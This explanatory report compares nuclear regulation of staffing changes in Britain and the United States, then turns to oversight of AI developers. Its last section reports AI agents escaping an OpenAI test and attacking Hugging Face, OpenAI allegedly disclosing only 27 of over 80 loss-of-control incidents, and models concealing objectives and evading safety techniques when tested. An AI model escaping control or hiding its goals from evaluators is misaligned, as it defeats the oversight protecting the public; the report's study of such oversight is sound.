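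Grading by expected harm would also depend on a probability that nobody knows well. One change might have a 50 percent chance of costing £20,000, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing £100 million. The expected loss is £10,000 in both cases, so a manager who graded by expected harm would give them the same grade. But if the true chance of the larger loss is 1 in 100, its expected loss is £1 million. The manager who wants the change is likely to underestimate that chance, and the independent review exists partly to check the estimate.

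An imaginative assessor can connect almost any change to a disaster. If every proposal went into Category 1, reviewers would have less time for the dangerous ones, and changes that improve safety would have to wait. ONR expects few changes to reach the top category, and its examples help assessors keep a sense of proportion. Assessors must therefore still judge which failures are plausible. In borderline cases, ONR wants companies to choose the higher category.

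The reorganization in the example makes a small cut in a small team, which suggests Category 3, as does the retirement of one engineer. Neither would require advance notice to ONR. Together they remove two of three engineers and leave the plant short of a skill it needs, so there is a good case for Category 2. ONR does not accept lower grades for parts of a change that, taken as a whole, would belong in Category 1 or 2. But two managers working separately could each grade their own proposal correctly and still miss the combined effect.

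### Assessment and the missing engineer

The assessor next compares the proposal with the baseline and asks what could go wrong during the transition and in the new structure. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that in most proposals the company will try to show that enough competent people remain, responsibilities are clear and training is planned. These general assurances reveal little on their own, so the assessor also looks for risks specific to the change.

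Some British companies use the hazard and operability study for this, a method borrowed from engineering. An independent chair takes representatives of the affected groups through a list of keywords, such as workload or emergency response, and asks what problems the change could cause in each area. The company then decides how to prevent each problem and what to do if prevention fails. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum offers a form with a column for evidence that the company has taken each precaution, which makes it harder to count a precaution as done when it has only been promised.

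The assessor should also talk to the people who do the work. ONR notes that many of them have unique knowledge of what their jobs require. In the example, the three engineers may know that one of them has applied for early retirement, even if the engineering director does not.

Without that conversation, each form contains correct arithmetic:

reorganization: 3 − 1 = 2 engineers, two required;

retirement scheme: 3 − 1 = 2 engineers, two required.

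The true result is

3 − 1 − 1 = 1 engineer.

This can happen because, under the British guidance, a company revises its baseline after it has carried out a change, or at the end of a major stage. If the reorganization is approved in January but the post does not disappear until September, the baseline shows three engineers all summer. Someone who assesses the retirement scheme in May will get the wrong answer even if they read the baseline correctly, because it still includes the post that is due to go.

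The assessor therefore has to check the register for changes that the company has approved but not completed. Comparing them in pairs soon becomes laborious, since 20 open changes make 190 pairs. It is simpler to keep a running total for each specialty. The seismic team's total would list two people required, three in post, one approved departure and one proposed departure, which would leave one person, one fewer than required. The guides require companies to consider cumulative effects, but they do not prescribe a running total.

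### Who challenges the proposal

Independent review gives the company another chance to notice problems with a proposal. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum wants every proposal to get some independent review, and higher-graded proposals to get more. For a change with a major effect, a qualified person from outside the project assesses the case, a committee endorses it, the regulator agrees to it, and a director or board member approves it. A line manager can approve a change with an insignificant effect once someone independent has checked the grade. Reviewers may come from another nuclear company. ONR adds that seniority alone does not make a person competent to carry out or review these assessments.

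Many companies have a committee that reviews organizational changes, and its members are well placed to notice when two proposals name the same team. But committees take time, so the Forum allows companies to handle lower-grade changes without one, provided that somebody independent reviews them. If different people review the two seismic proposals, they may both approve, even if they are competent. The Forum therefore recommends that a committee periodically review all recent changes, including the small ones, though in the example that review might come too late to keep the engineer.

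### Outsourcing and the intelligent-customer test

Suppose the company discovers the shortage and proposes to outsource half of the seismic work to a consultancy. The NEA would have the company identify which of the outsourced tasks could affect safety, how outsourcing might harm them, and what it will do about each risk. For instance, the company could lose its own knowledge, or the people managing the contract could be overworked.

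It also has to remain an intelligent customer, which ONR says includes recognizing where and when it needs work done and taking ownership of the result. If the consultancy reports that a water tank would survive an earthquake, somebody at the company has to know whether the calculation used the right ground motion and whether the bolts in the drawing match the bolts in the floor. Inspectors at British Energy had asked more bluntly whether the team could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared.

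The company might argue that one engineer could manage. The consultancy would take 120 of the 240 days of work, and supervising it would take perhaps 40 days. The remaining engineer would have

240 − 120 + 40 = 160 days

of work, exactly the time she has available. The workload fits, but she has no spare capacity and no colleague to check her judgment. When she is ill, nobody at the company can tell whether the consultancy's work is sound. A test that only compared hours would pass this arrangement, so the assessment has to ask separately what happens without her.

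ONR allows "embedded" contractors, who work under the company's own training and procedures, to hold baseline posts and even to act as the intelligent customer. This is practical where a skill is scarce, but it weakens the test, because a company could come to rely on contractors to judge other contractors. ONR expects the company to show in its baseline which posts contractors hold, and to keep enough direct employees to preserve its expertise. It sets no ratio of employees to contractors, so inspectors have to judge how many employees are enough.

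The Forum suggests stronger contract terms, several suppliers instead of one, and a plan for bringing the work back in-house. These measures reduce the risk that a supplier fails, but they don't help a company that can no longer recognize poor work.

### Implementation and fallback measures

After approval, the company writes an implementation plan that separates the actions it must finish before the change from those that can wait. The plan names the person responsible for each action and sets hold points, where the change stops until somebody has seen evidence that the earlier actions are complete. The company may also have a new team practise its work alongside the old one, or try the new arrangement in one department first.

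In the example, one hold point might keep the departing engineer in post until a replacement has qualified. The sponsor checks that the company is ready to proceed, and for higher grades a committee may also have to agree. These checks are most likely to fail when someone is in a hurry. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum observes that senior managers often want fast results and set some unrealistic deadlines. It also warns that going too slowly prolongs the stress on staff.

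A company should recheck an approved proposal if implementation is delayed. ONR expects companies to confirm that a proposal is still valid before carrying it out, taking account of other changes since approval. If the engineering director rechecked his January approval in August, he would find that one of his engineers had since left under the retirement scheme. This recheck may be the last chance to save the post.

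The company also prepares fallback measures in case the change goes wrong. The NEA's examples include hiring contractors temporarily, bringing back retired staff and restoring the previous management structure. Restoring the structure helps little if the people have gone, so the company has to prepare the fallback in advance. It could keep the abolished post in its budget for a year and agree with the retiring engineer that she will return for a set number of days if necessary. ONR suggests keeping the ability to reverse the change for a suitable period where the consequences could be serious.

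Training a successor after a specialist leaves is slow. If training a seismic engineer takes three years and the current one gives three months' notice, the plant would be one engineer short for 33 months, even if her successor started training on the day she resigned.

### Indicators for a reorganization

During and after the change, the company watches for signs of trouble. General measures are often too insensitive. A plant's injury rate or electricity output would hardly change if it lost a seismic engineer, and the company needs to find the problem before an earthquake. The NEA therefore advises companies to base indicators on the risks they found in the assessment. For the seismic team, these might be the hours worked, the age of the oldest calculation awaiting review, and the number of errors that reviewers find in safety cases.

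Even a well-chosen indicator can mislead. Reviewers may find fewer errors because the work has improved or because they are too busy to read it closely. Tracking several measures together helps, as does recording them before the change as a baseline. The company should also decide in advance what result would make it act. Otherwise a growing backlog can seem acceptable each month because it is only slightly larger than it was the month before.

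The British guides differ on whether overtime gives early warning. ONR lists it as a leading indicator, while the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum lists it as a lagging one, meaning a measure of results that have already occurred. Both views make sense, because overtime rises after a company has become short of staff but may rise well before an accident. The Forum's leading indicators give earlier warning and include vacancies, the number of skills held by only one person, staff with less than a year or two in their jobs, and the number of baseline changes in progress.

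In the seismic example, the number of skills held by only one person would rise by one when the second engineer left. Counting expected departures would reveal the problem before then.

### The review afterwards

The last step is a formal review of whether the change achieved its purpose, whether the expected risks materialized, and whether anything unexpected happened. Some British companies hold it within six months of completing the change. Either the person who runs the change procedure or the company's independent assurance staff may lead it. The reviewers use surveys and interviews, and might ask employees to rate their new workload on a scale from "much less" to "much more".

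Skipping this step is risky because, as the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum points out, later changes may build on an earlier one that the company wrongly assumes succeeded. The review can lead the company to take further action or even reverse the change. The company then updates the baseline, records what it has learned and closes the entry in the register. Some companies keep these records for up to 30 years, which helps future managers find out why a post was removed.

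Six months is long enough to discover confused responsibilities or excessive hours, but it may be too short to reveal a mistake in a safety case that nobody will need to reopen for several years. The NEA also suggests interim reviews for large or complicated changes.

Reviewing one change at a time can also repeat the original error. In the example, one review would find that the reorganization had saved a salary without disrupting the department, and another that the retirement scheme had met its target. ONR therefore expects regular reviews of all changes together. Some companies send their nuclear safety committee a summary every three, six or twelve months. By that stage, a summary would show that only one seismic engineer remained, and the company would have to rely on its fallback measures.

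### When someone leaves without warning

Employees also resign, fall ill and go on strike. A company has to handle these events outside the change procedure, but the NEA wants the procedure to apply if the company later decides to leave a post vacant or divide the work differently.

In Britain, ONR expects a formal risk assessment for any absence longer than four weeks. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum accepts that a company may be unable to approve an assessment in advance when someone with a short notice period resigns.

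The company therefore has to do most of its preparation in the baseline. Suppose it had cancelled the retirement scheme and gone ahead with the reorganization, which left the required two engineers. If one of them then resigned, the plant would be one short, even though the company had followed the procedure. Two is the number of engineers the work needs, with no allowance for losing one. The director who proposed removing the third post should have had to explain how the plant would cope with a resignation, for example by having a trainee close to qualifying.

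### Approval after the decision

Sometimes managers use the paperwork to approve a decision they have already made. The Forum reports that British companies still complete many assessments after the fact, because senior managers do not follow the procedure or understand why it matters. Inspectors found the same problem at British Energy more than 25 years earlier, when managers were signing forms for people who had already left.

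A late assessment can't prevent a mistake and may end up endorsing it. If the personnel department has accepted the engineer's retirement in writing, an assessor who discovers the shortage can only suggest ways to live with it. He is also under pressure to find those measures adequate, because otherwise he must report that the company has already made a mistake.

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum recommends training managers at different levels in the procedure and measuring compliance by counting assessments done after the change. ONR inspectors interview board members and executives to check whether they understand their part. ONR also expects a company planning redundancies to contact it before the legally required staff consultation begins. The most practical safeguard may be ONR's expectation that personnel systems mark baseline posts, because a clerk processing a retirement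 from one would then see that it needs an assessment. Training and compliance counts work less directly, and the senior managers who receive the counts may be the ones who ignored the procedure.

### Splitting a change to lower its grade

Managers have a reason to split a large change into small ones, because a Category 2 proposal requires at least 20 working days' notice to ONR and a more detailed risk assessment, while several Category 3 proposals could go ahead after local approval. Splitting can also be honest, since large changes are often safer in stages.

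Companies can keep the benefits of making a change in stages by writing an overarching proposal, which describes the whole change and its combined risks, before starting on the parts. The proposal does not by itself authorize any change. Each part still needs its own assessment and grade, and ONR expects those grades to reflect the combined risk. ONR also warns that the manager of one part may rely on people or arrangements that another part is about to remove.

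Independent checks on grading offer some protection, as do inspectors who search the register for similar or linked entries. These safeguards work best when the changes share an author or purpose. The two seismic proposals came separately from engineering and personnel, with no common purpose, and nobody was trying to avoid scrutiny. An inspector looking for a manager who had split up a reorganization could overlook both entries, but a running total for each specialty would reveal the shortage regardless of motive.

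### Baselines that record the staff a company happens to have

A baseline can also fail if the company revises it to match current staffing. Suppose the company had never worked out that it needed two seismic engineers and had written "three" because it employed three. It would change the entry to two after the reorganization and to one after the retirement. The baseline would match the staff at every annual review and never show a shortage. A manager could also dismiss the original figure as a historical accident, and the company would have no analysis to prove him wrong.

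ONR tells inspectors to look for evidence that staffing is adequate and not to accept a statement of the status quo. It wants companies to justify each staffing number, compare it with the staff in post and use indicators to test it. The Forum adds that a long-lasting gap between the baseline and the staff in post may mean that the baseline is wrong. That advice could also mislead a company into concluding that it never needed a long-vacant post, when the remaining staff have been covering the work with unpaid hours.

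ONR can accept weak evidence. A well-established organization may only need to show good operational and safety performance at its current staffing level. ONR considers a detailed analysis of every task impracticable and does not expect one. But British Energy had good results in the late 1990s even though it was short of experts. For a small specialty, a company can fairly easily estimate the work and the time available, as in the calculation that produced a need for two seismic engineers. It has good reason to do so, because in most years the plant's results would look the same with one seismic engineer as with three.

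## How the United States regulates organizational change

The United States has no general counterpart to Britain's Licence Condition 36. An American company needs the NRC's consent to sell a reactor, but usually not to dismiss the engineers who support it. The NRC considered in 1997 whether competition called for new safety rules, and its staff did so again in 2001. Both times, they found the existing rules broadly adequate.

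### The 1997 policy statement

The NRC published a draft policy on economic deregulation in September 1996 and received 32 comments, 14 of them from utilities or their representatives. New Jersey's ratepayer advocate wanted the agency to review every reactor owner's finances every two to five years. Schlissel Technical Consulting asked it to examine whether mergers would weaken well-run plants by spreading their managers over more reactors. Several other commenters asked the NRC not to hinder deregulation.

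In its final policy statement, the NRC called its regulations "generally sufficient, at this time". It promised to keep reviewing finances, identify every direct and indirect owner of a plant, work with the bodies that set electricity prices, and reconsider its rules as markets changed. These commitments gave companies no new duties. A policy statement explains how the NRC intends to act, so the NRC cannot fine a company for departing from one.

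The NRC said that reductions in staff and training budgets were a continuing concern. But it thought such problems often arose without deregulation and should be handled through its ordinary inspections. It had found no consistent relationship between a company's financial health and its general safety ratings, and it doubted that closer financial reviews would reveal whether a company could run its plants safely.

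Southern California Edison, a utility, suggested something close to the British approach. Companies evaluate changes to their plants under section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) to find out whether the changes need the NRC's approval. The utility proposed using the same review when a state created an independent operator for its electricity grid. The NRC replied only that it would keep evaluating such reviews through its oversight programs.

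The NRC's chairman sounded more worried a few weeks later at a nuclear industry conference in Britain. In *Sharing Regulatory Perspectives*, Jackson (1997) said assessments of several reactors had found deficiencies that "may stem from" pressure to produce electricity cheaply. That pressure could leave too little money for repairs and improvements. She said the NRC was developing measures, including leading indicators, to identify plants where economic stress might be harming safety.

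### Who may own a reactor

American rules are strictest about ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, implemented through 10 CFR 50.80, forbids transferring a reactor licence, or control of one, without the NRC's written consent. The NRC checks whether the new owner would have the technical qualifications, authority over the plant and money to run it safely.

The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued that placing a new holding company above a licensee should not require this review. At most, it wanted "negative consent", under which a deal goes ahead unless the regulator objects. The NRC rejected both ideas and said that the Act did not allow negative consent. American law was firmer than British practice on this point, since British inspectors had accepted British Energy as a parent company based on its assurances.

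Competition also threatened the funding for decommissioning. If the NRC closed an unsafe plant, its owner could lose the income needed to dismantle it. Three part-owners of reactors had filed for bankruptcy by 1997. Two kept paying their share of the costs and recovered, while the third was still in bankruptcy.

The NRC responded to liberalization with two rules in 1998, according to its *Fact Sheet on Effects of Electric Utility Deregulation*. One required companies to report on their decommissioning funds by March 1999 and at least every two years after that. The other streamlined the hearings on licence transfers so that companies could complete sales more quickly.

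According to the fact sheet, companies must also tell the NRC about planned changes in ownership or control, and about any significant change they are considering in a plant's "organizational and/or financial support". Read broadly, that phrase would cover a cut in engineering staff, but it appears in a passage about new ownership arrangements, so a company cutting staff without selling anything could reasonably conclude that it did not apply.

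### The 2001 assessment of consolidation

Between 1998 and mid-2001, companies applied to transfer the licences of about 80 reactors. In June 2001, the NRC published its staff's preliminary assessment of what this consolidation meant for the agency's own work (NRC, 2001). The assessment was a request for comments, so it created no duties.

The staff thought that efficient operation might improve safety but that excessive cost-cutting could do harm in the longer term. They said a company might lose the key people who find and fix problems, or a new head office might investigate the causes of only the more serious faults. Minor faults would then recur until one caused something worse. So far the staff had seen the opposite, and reported that companies had generally managed their mergers well.

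Some outsiders feared that an owner who had decided to sell a plant would stop investing in it. They wanted the NRC to make repairs a condition of the sale. The staff had seen no evidence of such neglect and recommended no special action.

The assessment relied heavily on the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC had introduced in 2000. The NRC rates each plant using inspection findings and performance indicators, such as the number of emergency shutdowns, and inspects it more if the results get worse. The staff described the process as "indicative" rather than "diagnostic". It shows that a plant has a problem, but leaves the company to find the cause if the problem is less serious.

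The staff therefore asked whether the NRC would notice the effects of bad job cuts in time. They expected it would, because such cuts should first lead to minor findings, which would grow more serious if the company ignored the causes. They were less sure about companies in sudden financial trouble. Special inspections of two California utilities in that position in 2001 found no harm to safety at their reactors. The staff still suggested that it might be prudent to have a special inspection ready for such cases, as some NRC offices had plans for strikes, and recommended studying the idea further.

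For cost-cutting in general, the staff recommended only continued monitoring. According to Beedle's (2001) *Public Comment on Preliminary Impact Assessment of Nuclear Industry Consolidation*, the industry agreed that existing oversight should identify such problems early. The NRC's *Commission Papers (SECY) for 2002* lists a further staff assessment, completed in July 2002. By then the discovery of severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cast doubt on the expectation that serious problems would first appear as minor ones.

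### Which changes need approval

The duties that do bind companies are spread across the NRC's regulations. The table lists them as they stood in May 2025, when the president ordered a rewrite of those regulations.

| Change | Rule (10 CFR) | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of a reactor, or a new parent company | 50.80 | Get written consent first |
| Fewer licensed operators on shift than the minimum | 50.54(m) | Get an exemption first |
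| Change to an organizational requirement in the technical specifications | 50.36 and 50.90 | Get a licence amendment first |
| Change that weakens a commitment in the quality-assurance program | 50.54(a) | Get approval first |
| Change that makes the emergency plan less effective | 50.54(q) | Get approval first |
| Other changes to the quality-assurance program or emergency plan | 50.54(a) and (q) | Report them afterwards |
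| Change to the organization described in the safety analysis report | 50.34 and 50.71(e) | Include it in the next update |
| Staff cut that affects none of these documents | None | Nothing |

The rules are most specific about control room staffing. A site with one reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift while the reactor is running. A plant with five crews must therefore employ at least 20 licensed operators to fill these positions. No rule sets a minimum number of engineers to check the plant's safety calculations.

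The technical specifications are operating limits that form part of the licence. Their administrative chapter requires clear lines of authority from top management down to the control room and sets qualifications for some staff. A company could not abolish a post named in that chapter without a licence amendment, but the chapter does not normally fix the size of an engineering department.

Quality assurance covers the checks that show whether people have done safety-related work correctly. The people who make these checks must have enough authority and independence to resist pressure over cost and schedule. In early 1999 the NRC amended 50.54(a) so that a company could reorganize these people without prior approval, as long as they kept that authority and independence. Britain, by contrast, tightened its regulation of organizational change a few months later, when it introduced Licence Condition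 36.

The NRC pays closer attention to emergency plans, partly because local authorities depend on them. When merged companies wanted to manage emergencies at several plants from one head office, the NRC's staff worried about the loss of local knowledge and of contacts with fire and police services. According to the 2001 assessment, the commissioners themselves had to approve any such centralized facility, as well as any emergency facility more than 25 miles from its plant.

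The safety analysis report describes the company's structure, responsibilities and staff qualifications, but the NRC may receive an update long after a change. A company could leave up to 24 months between updates, and each update had to include only changes made more than six months before it was filed. A reorganization that just missed the cut-off for one update could therefore stay out of the report for

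6 + 24 = 30 months.

The rule on plant changes, 50.59, does not normally apply to a reduction in staff because it covers equipment and procedures described in the safety analysis report.

### Rules older than competition

Most of these rules predate electricity liberalization. The requirement for consent to a transfer comes from the 1954 Act, and the NRC's predecessor issued the main quality-assurance criteria in 1970. The NRC adopted the modern rules on emergency plans and control-room staffing in 1980 and 1983, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor. The Energy Policy Act opened the way to wholesale competition in 1992.

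Liberalization therefore did not produce the American rules on organization. It led to the 1997 policy statement, the two 1998 rules, more detailed guidance on reviewing transfers, and the 2001 assessment. These dealt mainly with owners and money. In Britain, by contrast, inspectors who audited companies after staff cuts found shortages of expertise, and a new duty followed.

Competition may also have made the NRC more reluctant to add rules. Under the 2001 assessment, staff were to watch for harm from cost-cutting while staying "sensitive to reducing unnecessary regulatory burden". But the NRC said in 1997 that it was already trying to make regulation more efficient for reasons unrelated to deregulation, so competition was at most one influence.

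### A cut in head-office engineering

A hypothetical example shows how the two systems differ in practice. Suppose a company owns six reactors and employs 200 engineers at its head office. It decides to keep 140. The 60 who leave include two of its three earthquake safety specialists, so it has one left when it needs at least two. No reactor changes owner, and every control room keeps its full crews.

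In the United States, the company does not need consent under the transfer rule, because control of the licence has not changed. The staffing rule does not apply either, since none of the 60 is a licensed operator. The executive named as responsible for safety keeps the job, so the technical specifications stay the same. The quality auditors also stay and are as independent as before.

The emergency plan needs more care. Suppose four of the departing engineers would have advised the plants during an accident. The company trains four others to replace them, concludes that the plan is just as effective, and reports the change to the NRC within 30 days of making it. If it could not replace them, it would need NRC approval before weakening the plan. The company also eventually updates the safety analysis report, which may describe the engineering department by its functions without showing that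 only one earthquake specialist is left.

The company can therefore make all 60 cuts without prior approval. The NRC may still learn of them from employees who raise concerns or from the inspectors it stations at every plant, though those inspectors may know little about a head office in another state. It can also penalize the company if an unqualified person checks a calculation, but the penalty would come after the mistake.

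In Britain, the company would first have to assess the cut against its baseline. The cut would probably fall into Category 2, so the company would have to notify ONR in advance, and ONR could require its agreement before the cut went ahead. British companies do not always follow this procedure, but it gives someone a reason to count the earthquake specialists before any of the three leave.

### Millstone in the 1990s

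The Millstone plant in Connecticut, where Northeast Utilities ran three reactors, shows how much the NRC could miss under its older system of inspections and periodic ratings. In the early 1990s an engineer, George Galatis, objected that during refuelling the company moved all the fuel from the oldest reactor into a storage pool sooner than the safety analysis allowed. If the pool's cooling had failed, the hot fuel could have overheated the water. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency staff had known about the practice but had not realized that it conflicted with the plant's safety analysis report.

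After looking closely at Millstone, the NRC put it on its list of troubled plants in January 1996. All three reactors were out of service by the end of March, and the NRC required its commissioners' approval before any could restart. In October it ordered the company to hire independent overseers to watch how the company treated employees who raised safety concerns. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again. The NRC could intervene deeply in a company's organization, but at Millstone it did so only after years of decline.

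Commercial pressure may have contributed, but how much is unclear. Connecticut did not pass its retail competition law until 1998, two years after the shutdowns. The scholars Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal later argued that managers had held down spending on the reactors because they expected competition. Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, cited Millstone in its comments on the 1997 policy. The NRC recorded the group's complaint that the agency "cannot accurately determine" how far economics was reducing safety margins. The complaint was fair whatever had caused the trouble at Millstone, because the NRC seldom examined companies' budget decisions and so would struggle to distinguish commercial pressure from bad management.

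### Davis-Besse in 2002

An incident at the Davis-Besse plant tested the new oversight process two years after it began. In March 2002 workers found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

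The NRC had rated Davis-Besse a good performer. The corrosion did not cause emergency shutdowns or show up in the other performance indicators. There were physical signs, such as filters that clogged far more often than normal and deposits of boric acid on the lid, but neither the company nor the NRC connected them. An NRC task force concluded that the agency had failed to bring together information it already had when it assessed the plant.

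A more specific kind of oversight led to the discovery. After cracked nozzles turned up at other plants, the NRC asked companies in August 2001 to inspect their own, and to do so by the end of the year at the most vulnerable plants. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date in February. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so largely to limit the financial cost to the company, but the NRC's chairman disputed this conclusion.

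After the discovery, the NRC set up a special oversight panel and told Congress that the plant would not restart until the agency was satisfied that the company had resolved every safety concern (NRC, 2002). Resolving them took two years. FirstEnergy's own investigation blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety. Competition could encourage this, but the leak had begun several years before Ohio opened its retail market in 2001, and a manager at a traditional utility might also have wanted to avoid a shutdown.

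In 2006 the NRC added aspects of safety culture, including how a company manages organizational change, to its oversight process. Inspectors normally considered these aspects only after finding a performance problem. Doing so could help them explain a decline, but it did not give the NRC notice of a reorganization.

Millstone and Davis-Besse show that a plant can hold a good rating, or avoid serious regulatory action, while a dangerous problem develops. They do not prove that Britain's rule would have worked better, because both plants deteriorated over years and investigators did not trace either failure to a single reorganization that a company could have assessed in advance.

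### Weighing the American approach

The American system can be defended first on its results. Later comparisons of reactors that were sold with those that were not found no deterioration in the available measures of safety, and output rose. The NRC also had far more staff per reactor than its British counterpart, so it had less need to rely on the company's own assessments. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Third National Report* (2004), the other countries at the second review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety concluded that the United States complied with the treaty, so a country can evidently comply without a licence condition like Britain's.

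American managers can also merge duplicate departments or replace a weak manager without waiting for official approval, and they remain clearly responsible for the result.

The main criticism of the system is that it reacts to results, which may appear years after the engineers have left. The rules also protect the jobs that are easiest to count. A company that leaves one operator off a shift breaks a clear rule, but it can lose its last specialist in a subject without breaking any.

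Requiring companies to give notice of large cuts in safety-related engineering, with a short assessment, could reduce much of this weakness without requiring the NRC to approve reorganizations. The NRC could then decide which head offices to inspect while the experts were still there. Companies would bear some cost and might object to revealing their plans early. But the NRC already reviews confidential plans when companies merge, and cutting 60 engineers can affect safety more than creating a new holding company.

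### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and license reactors faster. By September 2026 the work covered 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The NRC had also revised its Reactor Oversight Process and completed its own reorganization.

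Most of the new rules were still proposals at that point. In July, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing. *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance) counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August and said that the NRC had nearly finished proposing the rewrite. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that one proposal would change licensing and oversight at both existing and new plants. That proposal's aims include removing outdated requirements and giving companies more flexibility, so it could affect some of the duties in the table above.

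The rules the NRC completed that autumn dealt with other matters. In October it made the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, allowing applicants for commercial licences to use test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Later that month the NRC set faster tracks for contested licensing hearings, with a target of about six months for the simplest cases, Newsroom America reported.

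In November the NRC announced a narrower role for its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts that Congress established to review reactor hazards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on new designs and other issues that matter most for safety. The NRC's chairman said this would focus the committee's expertise where it is most useful. The change could also leave fewer independent reviewers looking at familiar designs, such as the type of reactor in which the Davis-Besse corrosion occurred.

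The Senate letter supported efficient regulation but asked whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects of so many reforms on safety and on its own independence. It requested a list of every requirement affected, the reasons for each change, and the formal objections NRC staff had filed. British inspectors put similar questions to a power company that makes many changes at once. These questions matter in the United States because the rules leave most staff cuts to the company's judgment, and NRC inspectors have to notice when that judgment is wrong.

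## How commercial pressure on AI developers compares with that on nuclear companies

British Energy sold electricity in a mature market and expected part of its profit to come from staff cuts. The companies that train the most capable AI models, by contrast, are hiring quickly, their sales are multiplying, and each wants to release its next model before its rivals do. A procedure designed to catch badly planned staff cuts could miss much of what goes wrong at these companies.

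The British procedure also relied on conditions it did not create. One licensee was legally responsible for each site, a detailed safety case described what kept the site safe, and a regulator could inspect the site and stop work. Plants changed slowly, and a company could link particular posts to particular safety functions. In late 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, met only some of these conditions, and those only partly.

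### Who is legally responsible

A nuclear licence establishes in advance who is responsible for a site, but for an American AI developer, a court may have to decide who is responsible after something goes wrong. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he named the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

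Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. He wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices, which could cost it far more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. A licensing system would answer that complaint because it would bind every developer to the same conditions.

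Responsibility inside a developer can also be complicated. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. The trust is a more substantial safeguard than the assurances British Energy gave its inspectors, but no outside authority can require Anthropic to keep it.

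### Risk reports and safety cases

The closest thing Anthropic has to a safety case is its Risk Report. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Besides test results, each report must describe how the company's models could cause a catastrophe, what precautions are in place and how much risk remains.

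A nuclear company, however, needs its safety case before it operates a plant. When Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and may use the model in the meantime.

Anthropic also promises to keep its precautions as the report describes them or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. If the team that monitors its models lost half its members a week after a report came out, the public might not learn of this for up to six months, or at all if the company did not think it noteworthy. The British rules would have required someone to assess a planned cut of that kind before it was made.

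The standard of proof differs too. A British nuclear company must reduce risk as low as is reasonably practicable, whereas Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the danger that other developers already create, but a nuclear company could not defend a weak cooling system by pointing out that a competitor's was worse. If Anthropic's argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve the report.

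The evidence may also become less reliable as the models improve, because a model, unlike a pump in a nuclear plant, may behave differently when it is being tested. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce the company's ability to measure their alignment.

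### Who can inspect a developer and stop its work

Bonta opened his investigation in September, issued a subpoena on the 30th and sued in mid-November, four months after the attack. He still needs a judge to order any change at OpenAI, whereas ONR can order a licensee to halt a reorganization without going to court.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The administration therefore already has some influence over releases, though without the legal basis that the bill would provide. A White House body called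 the SI Force has also given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

These powers mainly concern models, so an official who approved a model might not hear if the company later broke up the team that tested it.

Outside reviewers can already examine some of Anthropic's work. Its policy requires at least one external review when a Risk Report covers a model above a certain capability level and the public version omits important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and may publish their disagreements. METR, an independent evaluator, did so in November 2026, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Such a review can embarrass a company, but the reviewer cannot stop the company from doing anything.

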